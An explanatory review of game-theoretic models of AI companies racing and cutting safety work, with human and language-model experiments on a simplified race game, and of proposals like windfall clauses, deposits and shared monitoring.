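With more than two options, cooperation could be harder or easier than the game implies. It could be harder because a company can cut its safety spending gradually, and each cut may be too small for its rivals to notice. It could be easier because companies can also build trust gradually. If Alder and Birch divide their agreement into ten steps, each worth a tenth of the original payoffs, Alder risks 0.2 points on the first step instead of 2, and it can see what Birch does before taking the next. Askell and colleagues recommend this approach for openness, with companies gradually revealing more about their work.

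Defection can also be unintentional, as it may have been when OpenAI and Anthropic overrated their test environments. Raising the penalty for defecting has little effect on a company that believes it is cooperating, though it might prompt the company to check. Sharing test methods might be more effective.

The most serious of the admitted simplifications is that each company can see exactly what the other has done. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Kenneth Oye made the ability to tell cooperation from defection one of the conditions for reciprocity. Suppose Alder and Birch both play Tit for Tat but occasionally misread each other. One misreading sets off a run of retaliation that lasts until another misreading ends it. In the long run they spend about a quarter of their time in each cell of the table, so they average 4 points a round instead of 6, however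 rare the mistakes are. Askell and colleagues mention the usual remedy, which is to forgive an occasional defection. But a rival who knows that Alder will overlook one lapse in ten can exploit this by defecting occasionally.

The number of companies also matters. Suppose Alder needs all four of its rivals to cooperate and is 90 per cent sure that each will. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four cooperate is about 66 per cent, just below the two-thirds that Alder needs.

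### Whether companies want the safer outcome

All of this assumes that *a* is larger than *d*, so that companies themselves do better when everyone is careful. Askell and colleagues believed many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society. If they were wrong, the companies would be content with the race, and the harm would fall on everyone else. The companies would have no collective action problem, so helping them trust each other would be pointless, and governments would have to force them to change.

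The paper offers little evidence for this belief. It mentions that AI companies increasingly had safety and ethics teams, took part in voluntary efforts to write principles, and in some cases asked for regulation. It also mentions employees who cared about the social effects of their work. A company might do the first three for its reputation. Its conduct in the race is no better guide, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company that wants mutual restraint defects just as readily as one that doesn't care.

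Willingness to pay would be a better test of how much a company would gain from cooperation. In the starting table, each company gains 4 points when both cooperate instead of both defecting, a gain that Askell and colleagues call the cooperation surplus. Each should therefore be willing to pay the equivalent of up to 4 points for something that guarantees cooperation, such as a shared inspectorate. A company that says it wants safer development but won't pay anything towards a mechanism that would work probably has little to gain from cooperation.

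Some companies may also gain from the surplus while others lose. A market leader might get 6 points from a race and only 5 from cooperation, while its rival gets 2 from a race and 6 from cooperation. Cooperation would raise their combined total from 8 points to 11, but the leader would have no reason to agree. Another footnote in the paper proposes redistribution. If the rival gave the leader 2 points, the leader would have 7 and the rival 4, and both would be better off than in a race.

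Companies also have to convince their rivals that they want the safer outcome. Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that costly signals can do this if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A company that delays a profitable model for safety testing therefore gives its rivals better evidence than one that publishes a promise, if they can tell that safety was the reason for the delay.

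## Mathematical models of a race in which developers cut safety

In the payoff matrix, each company has two options and none is ahead or behind. Researchers have also built models that include each company's position in the race, because a company with a comfortable lead risks less by doing safety work than one that is level with a rival. Askell and colleagues drew on the best known of these models. Some later models support their advice, and others suggest that parts of it could backfire.

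### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI system. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and build their own on it.

Each team has a capability, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60 per cent chance that its AI destroys everything the teams value. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning without one is worth 1.

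The value of losing depends on *enmity*, which measures how much the teams dislike seeing a rival win. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. At 0.5, it values a rival's safe victory halfway between its own safe victory and a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second-placed team, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second-placed team can win by going just below 0.4. Winning is then worth almost 0.4 to it, and losing is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4, the second-placed team has to go below 0.2 to win. Winning is then worth less than 0.2 to it, and losing is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so it does not overtake. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, with a 60 per cent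 chance of disaster.

In general, a team that trails by Δ can match a leader with safety *s* by choosing *s* − Δ. Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is greater than the value of losing, (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. This is true whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

s = Δ / e

The leader can be perfectly safe if its lead is at least as large as the enmity, which is 0.5 in the example.

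Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are then usually closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. On average, the leader is ahead by a third of the maximum with two teams and by a sixth with five.

They also found that teams that know more about their position in the race can be more dangerous. In the extreme case, enmity is 1 and each team has to choose its safety level without knowing any team's capability, including its own. With *n* equal teams, each has a 1-in-*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level by one percentage point, its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins falls by a point, but its chance of winning rises by a point. The two effects balance when its safety level is 1/*n*. The table compares these uninformed teams with teams that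 know every team's capability.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | Average chance if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

An uninformed team slightly improves its chance of winning by making a small cut in safety. A team that knows it is just behind can see exactly how small a cut would win the race, and the leader can see this too. Information makes a larger difference when capability matters more. With a maximum capability of 2, two uninformed teams would choose perfect safety, but two informed teams would face an average risk of 42 per cent because they sometimes find that they are nearly level.

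This information paradox conflicts less than it appears to with Askell and colleagues' recommendation of more openness between developers. The paradox concerns knowledge of who is ahead, while they mostly wanted developers to be open about how careful they were being.

### When regulation helps and when it harms

Unlike the teams in that model, which calculate their best move, the 100 simulated developers in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) tend to copy whatever behaviour is working for others. They race in pairs over a number of rounds, with small earnings in each round and a large prize at the end. Safe developers pay a cost in every round. Unsafe developers pay nothing and work faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their winnings, and a monitor may catch them and cancel their earnings for the round. A third group plays Tit for Tat.

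In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Suppose unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive 1.5 times as often, but each developer keeps its winnings only if it avoids a setback, which has probability *p*. The developers are collectively better off being safe if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* must be above one third.

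The danger must be much greater for safety to benefit a single developer than for it to benefit all developers together. Two developers of the same kind share the prize. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one gets nothing and the unsafe one takes the whole prize. An unsafe developer gets its winnings only if it has no setback. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, being safe is the better choice only when *p*, the chance of a setback, is above 78 per cent. More generally, if unsafe developers work *s* times as fast, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but a single developer does better by being safe only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

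When the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, the developers would all do better by being safe but learn to be unsafe, so regulation helps. Above 78 per cent they are safe anyway, so regulation has no effect. Below 33 per cent they earn the most by cutting corners, and Han and colleagues concluded that forcing them to be safe could do harm by delaying the benefits.

This range contains both games from the payoff matrix. Between a third and two-thirds, a developer is in a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation requires someone to change the payoffs. Between two-thirds and 78 per cent, the game is a stag hunt, and developers would cooperate if they trusted each other enough.

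I would be careful with the conclusion that regulation can do harm, because Han and colleagues measured social welfare by the developers' average winnings and left the public out of the model. At a 30 per cent risk of disaster, recklessness scores slightly higher than safe work on this measure because 1.5 × 0.7 is 1.05. Their results still held when a setback also hurt the other developers in the race, but including harm to outsiders would lower the 33 per cent threshold, perhaps by a lot.

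In a long race, the earnings in each round matter more than the distant prize. Safe developers and those who copy their opponents then tend to become the most common, provided that setbacks or getting caught are likely enough. In some long races developers are more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues thought that policy should then encourage risk-taking. A regulator would therefore have to know how long the race will last, and AI developers themselves disagree about this.

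### Agreeing beforehand to share the winnings

Enmity is high when the winner takes nearly everything, so dividing the prize is one way to lower it. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, under which AI companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The aim was to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. Bova and colleagues asked whether the promise would also make the race safer.

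In the earlier example, the leader had a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. Suppose both teams have now promised to give away half of the prize. Each team values the donations slightly less than its own money, so assume that a prize donated in full would be worth 0.8 to each, whoever won. A team's own safe victory is then worth 0.9 to it and a rival's safe victory 0.65, so the difference between them falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.72 without being overtaken, which reduces the chance of disaster from 60 to 28 per cent.

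Both teams also do better. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65 and the second-placed team's from 0.2 to about 0.47, because a smaller prize that survives is worth more than a larger one that probably won't. If they promised about 65 per cent, perfect safety could be in the leader's interest. In the terms of the 2019 paper, the clause provides Low Advantage, since the winner keeps less, and Low Exposure, since the loser gets something.

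Bova and colleagues modeled a windfall clause, a pledge by AI companies to donate part of any extremely large profits. They found that companies often gain by joining before a clear leader has emerged, and that they gain most when the race is most dangerous. Companies rarely want to leave after learning who is ahead. Because some companies may wait for others to sign, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor joins.

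The effect of a donation depends on which causes receive the money. If the teams thought the winner's causes were as bad as a disaster, even a large donation would not change the leader's level of safety. The model also assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. Their finding that companies rarely want to withdraw during the race is weak evidence about whether the winner would hand over the money afterwards.

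### Two firms that can slow down

In the models so far, a developer chooses a level of safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh instead model two firms that choose their speed and can change it at any time. Fudenberg and Koh list the 2019 paper among earlier analyses of AI competition that did not develop formal models.

A safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed, slower than the firms' maximum speed of development. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow as capability moves further above the threshold. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but it rises if both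 advance together. *Racing* means developing at full speed, and *pacing* means staying level with the threshold.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety advances at half of the firms' maximum speed. The firms' profits grow faster if both race than if both pace, by 0.5 per unit of time. If the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike, is below 0.5, the risk is too small to outweigh this gain, so each firm would rather race than pace, and no promise to pace forever will hold.

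Slowing down is harder to justify if the rival will race anyway. A firm with a small lead can slow to the speed of the threshold until its rival catches up. This removes the danger for a while, but the firm values its own capability more than joint progress, and it loses 1 per unit of time in growth while it waits. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1.

With a hazard between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable. At 0.9, two firms that start level at the threshold each earn 0.40 times their initial rate of profit if both pace and 0.34 times if both race. Both would prefer to pace, but neither gains by slowing down if its rival never will, so their situation resembles a stag hunt.

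Faster safety research, more patient firms and greater danger all make pacing easier, and the effect of danger fits what Askell and colleagues called Shared Downside. But when the risk rises steadily above the threshold, two firms that expect each other to race can still get stuck racing, even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can. Firms in the model cannot speed up safety research, so it covers when rivals slow down but not how they choose between spending on safety and spending on speed.

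### Why a larger disaster might not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a very different conclusion about Shared Downside. In its model, two rivals, mainly meant to represent the United States and China, decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize.

Suppose deploying an AI costs 10, the AI is safe with probability 0.8, and a disaster would cost each side 100. Each side then expects to lose 20 to disaster, whichever side deploys. If the prize is worth *V*, the side that deploys first expects 0.8*V* − 20 − 10, and the other expects −20. Both sides bear the expected loss of 20, so it doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second. Going first is better when *V* is above 12.5, but deploying makes a loss until *V* reaches 37.5. Tan calls the interval between these values the "suicide region". If a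 disaster cost 500, the interval would run from 12.5 to 137.5, so a worse disaster increases the expected loss from deploying but doesn't make deployment less likely.

Tan argues that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", wouldn't slow the race, because the winner's prize would be as large as before. Askell and colleagues were more hopeful, suggesting that a company might become more cautious after learning that it had underestimated the damage.

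The main question is whether one side's restraint makes a disaster less likely. If *V* is 20, going first is worth −14 and going second is worth −20, but neither side loses anything as long as neither deploys. Tan assumes that the rival is about to deploy, so waiting achieves nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to each other, so one firm can lead the other to slow down by slowing down itself. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) allow that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and point out that a country can influence whether its opponent races. If they are right, Tan's result describes the last stage of a race that has already gone badly, and cooperation could succeed before then.

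Tan also shows how a developer's belief that its own AI is safer can make matters worse. Suppose one side thinks its AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Going first then seems to reduce its expected loss by 10, which cancels the cost of deploying, so it should deploy however small the prize. Its rival may believe the same about its own AI and reach the same conclusion.

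Sharing the prize would help here as well. If the loser received 40 per cent in the original example, going first would become attractive only when *V* reached 62.5, the same point at which deployment benefits the two sides taken together. A penalty that falls only on the side that deploys would also work, because it wouldn't cancel out. Tan proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they release an AI without an independent safety certificate. To close the interval completely, the deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from a disaster, which Tan admits nobody could afford, but a smaller deposit would still narrow it.

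### How much faster rivals might go

The models above explain why rivals go too fast but don't date the race. The economist Gan (2026) tries to do so in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

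| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

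The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, so the labs would choose it if they could bind one another. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. Under the common rule, the month must lower the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points to make up for the cost of getting the money later. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 cover the same cost of waiting, 0.5 arise because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 come from the chance to win the prize ahead of the others.

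If only one of the three labs slows to the common-rule level, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for everyone would achieve. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs increased their capability research to 75 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe fell only to 54 per cent. This is a serious problem for the 2019 proposal, in which companies cooperate on safety and compete on everything else. In Gan's model, a faster race offsets some of the benefit of extra safety work unless the labs also agree on speed, and the White House accord of September 2026 does not include such an agreement.

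The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes his numbers as a scenario and "not estimates". He also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of competition in the model to produce that result. The model therefore shows how much slower labs would go under a common rule if competition explains their speed, but it can't show that competition does explain it.

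The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on the model's inputs. When full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk, removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap, but only 39 per cent if the labs have already been made to count the full danger of their own research. At a 25 per cent risk, the figures are 69 and 20 per cent. Below a risk of about 12 per cent, no contest, however strong, makes the labs race at the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but he argues that his figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff.

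### What rivals should know about each other

Hidden information makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a result that seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. AI companies usually have more capable models in house than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build a lead its rival will never close.

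If the hazard above the threshold is constant at 0.9 and the other numbers are unchanged, pacing lasts only if each firm discovers the other's acceleration within about 0.6 units of time. A firm that races for that long runs roughly a 42 per cent chance of disaster. With a longer delay, a firm gains more by cheating than the 0.40 it gets by keeping its word. Pacing can survive any delay if the hazard is above 1, but it cannot last if the hazard is below 0.5, however quickly firms discover each other's acceleration.

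The two results are compatible because only Fudenberg and Koh's model lets developers respond to what a rival does. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close behind gives them a reason to cut it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so knowing each other's capabilities lets each firm check whether the other has kept to the agreed speed and punish it if it hasn't.

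Tan argues that reliable monitoring calms the early stages of a race but is less useful near the end. Early on, a leader who can see that its rival is years away from deployment has time for safety work. Once the rival is close, the lagging side can see that it is about to lose everything, and it may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

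A company can be open about its safety conduct, including how long it tests its models, what would make it delay a release and whether it followed its own rules, without revealing how good its next model is. This is closer to the openness that Askell and colleagues recommended to build trust. The information paradox is not a reason to oppose it, because developers in that model can't observe a rival's safety level before choosing their own. In Han and colleagues' model, the developers who copy their opponents' behaviour also need to see whether an opponent was safe in the previous round.

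The two kinds of openness overlap in practice. A safety report that describes what a new model can do in a cyberattack also reveals how advanced its developer is. An outside evaluator could reduce the overlap by confirming that a company has kept its promises without publishing the details. Fudenberg and Koh mention that evaluators embedded in companies could instead reveal internal progress sooner, shortening the delay that makes cheating worthwhile. Whether that is wise depends on whether the companies have already agreed on a pace. Without an agreement, a company that hears of a rival's progress earlier may just learn how much faster it has to go.

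Publishing research could have the opposite effect from publishing one's position. In Gan's model, if all labs immediately release everything they learn about capability, no lab can get ahead. Each lab's research also moves every lab forward, so each lab takes the whole danger into account and slows to the pace of the common rule. Gan concedes that real publication falls short of this because labs publish late, keep some findings private, and can't stop foreign rivals from using the rest.

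### Cooperation that speeds up the work

Companies can also cooperate in ways that have little to do with safety. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) extends Tan's model to labs that pool computing power, data and designs. In the model, pooling makes each lab's technology more valuable, so the lab deploys it sooner and has less time for safety research.

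In Tan's and Kapelko's models, the probability that an AI is safe rises with the time spent on safety research, but more and more slowly. If five years of research give a 63 per cent chance of safety, four years give about 55 per cent. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100, cutting the fifth year raises the expected loss from 37 to 45, even if both labs profit from the deal.

Kapelko proposes that a voluntary broker arrange such deals, charge a fee equal to the added expected damage (the "Pigouvian" part, after the economist Arthur Pigou) and spend the money on alignment research. The scheme fails if too much of that research also makes AI more capable. Arranging more deals doesn't help then, because each one speeds up the race more than it improves safety.

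Askell and colleagues asked for cooperation on safety, not pooled resources, but they also recommended joint work on shared research problems, which can save time. Two companies that develop a common testing tool might use the saved months to test more thoroughly or to release their models earlier. Only more thorough testing clearly makes the race safer, so an agreement to share tools would be more useful if it also set a minimum testing period.

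### What the models can and can't settle

A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which can be enough to refute a general claim. In some consistent models, more transparency does not make a race safer, and in some, a worse shared disaster does not make rivals more careful, so neither effect always holds. The models also help identify questions about a real race, such as whether developers can respond to each other in time.

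The models don't show whether AI companies resemble their players. No one has measured enmity between the companies, and Gan had to assume how much of a lab's future value depends on winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, and if they are right, the prize is smaller than Tan assumes. In all of the models, safety also competes with speed, either because safety work slows a developer down or because a developer has to go slowly to be safe. Askell and colleagues accepted that safety work can sometimes speed a company up, and where it does, the company has no reason to cut it.

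In most of these models, the players also agree about the danger, but real developers don't. Tan's example of two sides who each trust their own safety work more than the other's shows how much a disagreement of ten percentage points can matter. Han and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they had turned to theory because data on the AI race was hard to get. Even with good data on the companies, a modeller would need to know how people choose when they are behind and could catch up by taking a risk.

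## Experiments in which people and language models play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified AI race for money. The race is similar to the one simulated in *To regulate or not*, and Han worked on those simulations too.

### The rules

Each player ran an imaginary company and competed against one anonymous opponent. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice. A Safe move took the company 1 step forward and an Unsafe move 1.5. The companies also split 4 points in proportion to how far each had moved that round, and a company that chose Safe spent 1 point on safety work. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe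 company earned 2.4 points and the Safe one 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew in advance which round would be the last. The company that had moved furthest then won 100 points. If the companies tied, each got 50.

After the race, the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of its moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner that had been Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. In a tie both companies ran this risk, but a company that lost the race always kept its points.

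The table shows how many points a player could expect from making the same choice in every round. The letters come from the 2019 payoff matrix, and the last column applies its trust threshold.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe (*a*) | Safe against Unsafe (*b*) | Unsafe against Safe (*c*) | Both Unsafe (*d*) | Safe pays if the chance of a Safe rival is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | never high enough |
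| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | above 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | above 3% |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so there is no collective action problem. At 60 and 90 per cent, the race is a stag hunt.

Players could also mix their moves, which makes Safe play harder to sustain. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90 per cent, that move carries a risk of only 10 per cent. The player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

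### What people did

Between June 2024 and July 2025, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Everyone who finished received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn up to £5 more. The 100-point prize was worth £2.

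Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. But from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe moves.

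The trust threshold falls from 68 to 3 per cent between those two groups, so a player who reasoned as the 2019 paper assumes should have behaved very differently in them. Perhaps players didn't work out what the higher risk meant, or thought a few Unsafe moves were still worth the risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after seeing the early results. Its players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that controlled for the players' backgrounds. More than two-thirds of the 10 per cent group came from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter of the 60 per cent group, so the lower risk may not fully explain the difference.

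### Answering a rival and falling behind

When their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Anyone who checks for enough patterns will find some by chance, so these results need a new experiment to confirm them.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, the estimated chance was about 65 per cent if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Some of this may not be copying, because two reckless players would both choose Unsafe often even if they ignored each other. In a second regression, which allowed for differences between pairs, the figure was 57 per cent and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, the pattern is consistent with experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which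 people often play something like Tit for Tat.

The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title implies. Players who were behind did choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In the most detailed regression, being one full step behind raised a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 per cent, but only when both companies had just chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate was reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effect of being behind was significant in only one of four versions of the analysis, and only barely (p = 0.048).

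An effect of lagging is also hard to detect in this game. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so reckless players tend to become leaders, which could hide a real tendency among laggards to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these patterns as cause and effect. To test whether falling behind makes people reckless, an experimenter would have to give randomly chosen players a head start.

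### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment in which language models played the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors, so the two studies are not independent. Each of seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played 30 races against a copy of itself. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe. The figures for people leave out the first round.

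| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The three Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, as Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people to do. Claude Opus 5 responded more strongly to risk, playing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This is close to the best policy for a player matched with its own copy, since two Safe players earn more than two Unsafe ones only when the maximum risk is above about 13 per cent.

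GPT-5.4 nano had nearly the same average as people. Individual people, however, ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, while most of the models stayed within a narrow band. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven groups of similar play. People appeared in all eleven groups, whereas 95 per cent of GPT-5 nano's races fell into three mostly Safe ones.

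Pham and colleagues also trained a program to predict each player's next move from the state of the race. The rival's previous move carried 48 per cent of the weight in the predictions for people and 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. It carried only 4 per cent for GPT-5 nano, for which the distance between the companies mattered most. The program scored only 54 per cent at predicting people's moves, on a measure where guessing scores 50, so although people responded to their rivals, most of what they did remains unexplained.

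The models' choices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive at six levels, from very cautious to very fond of risk. In the models they tested this way, moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. No rule change in the game with human players had an effect that large. If a policymaker used such models to simulate rival companies, the results would mostly reflect the temperament written into the prompt.

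It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-7B was not one of the seven models, and larger models may do better.

### Races with three to five companies

Askell and colleagues had left open whether more developers would make the problem worse. Pham and colleagues ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. For GPT-5.4 nano the figures were 84, 87 and 84 per cent, so neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies rose.

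Adding companies to the race also made safety harder to afford, because all the companies still split 4 points a round while each Safe company still paid 1 point for safety. If everyone is Safe, each company earns 1 point a round in a race of two and loses 0.2 in a race of five. The experiment can't separate the effect of this squeeze on earnings from the effect of having more rivals.

When the prompt did not describe the executive, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. Fernández Domingos and Han reported that people, too, chose Unsafe less often when leading than when last. When the prompt described an executive who liked risk, the model chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal, too, occurs because Unsafe moves put companies in the lead.

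### One-off dilemmas

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of a simple game. In one, the head of machine learning at an AI company must decide whether to delay a product to finish its safety work or rush it out, while a rival faces the same choice. The paper does not score the AI-company stories separately, but it reports results for all 490 prisoner's dilemmas, whose subjects range from weapons to medical trials.

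When two copies of the same model played each other, both cooperated in 47 per cent of these dilemmas on average. The rate was 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, Claude Opus 4.5 never cooperated. Its cooperation evidently came from details in the stories, such as patients or weapons, and not from the structure of the game.

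Cobben and colleagues also tested the effect of giving a model more reason to trust the other side. In some versions, the prompt included a message from the other party promising to cooperate, or a contract binding it to do so. In games of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The share of crashes in these games rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with the message and 38 per cent with the contract, because models that expected the other driver to swerve often drove straight on. This is the exception that Askell and colleagues made for anti-coordination games, where trust gives a player a reason to defect.

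Of the additions Cobben and colleagues tried, advice from a respected mediator worked best, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points across all types of game. But the mediator told the model which action to take, so the gain may come from following instructions and have little to do with trust.

### How the results fit the five factors

High Trust receives the most support, because people tended to respond to a rival's last move. In the human experiment, however, each player saw the rival's choice as soon as both had moved, whereas AI companies often learn late, or never, how much testing a rival did. This difference is a reason to take seriously the 2019 paper's call for openness about safety work.

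The results bear less directly on Low Exposure. Players who fall behind may take risks because they feel what they lost by being careful, and a company that could tolerate falling somewhat behind would feel less of this pressure. But the experiment did not vary this loss. A player who stayed Safe against an Unsafe rival could expect 5.4 points in every group.

The experiment also didn't settle whether close rivals are the most dangerous, as they are in *Racing to the Precipice*. The regressions assumed that each extra step of distance changes behaviour by the same amount, so they couldn't detect a special danger when two companies are almost level. If laggards do take more risks the further they fall behind, a wide gap would make the leader more cautious and the other companies less so.

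The setback works like a penalty for cutting corners, because it reduces the winner's reward for being Unsafe whether or not the rival is Safe. It therefore affects both Low Advantage and Shared Downside. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent had no visible effect on how people played. The setback is a poor test of Shared Downside because it never harmed the loser or anyone outside the game. Neither experiment varied the reward for mutual safety, so neither tested Shared Upside.

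The experiments also left out much of what shapes a company's choices. The players had no board, customers, courts or regulators to answer to, and no investors who might leave if they fell behind. These could push a real company in either direction. An investor's threat to leave is worse than losing a £2 prize, while the prospect of a lawsuit might make a company more careful than an anonymous player. The 56 per cent therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI companies would cut corners, and the language models had no money at stake.

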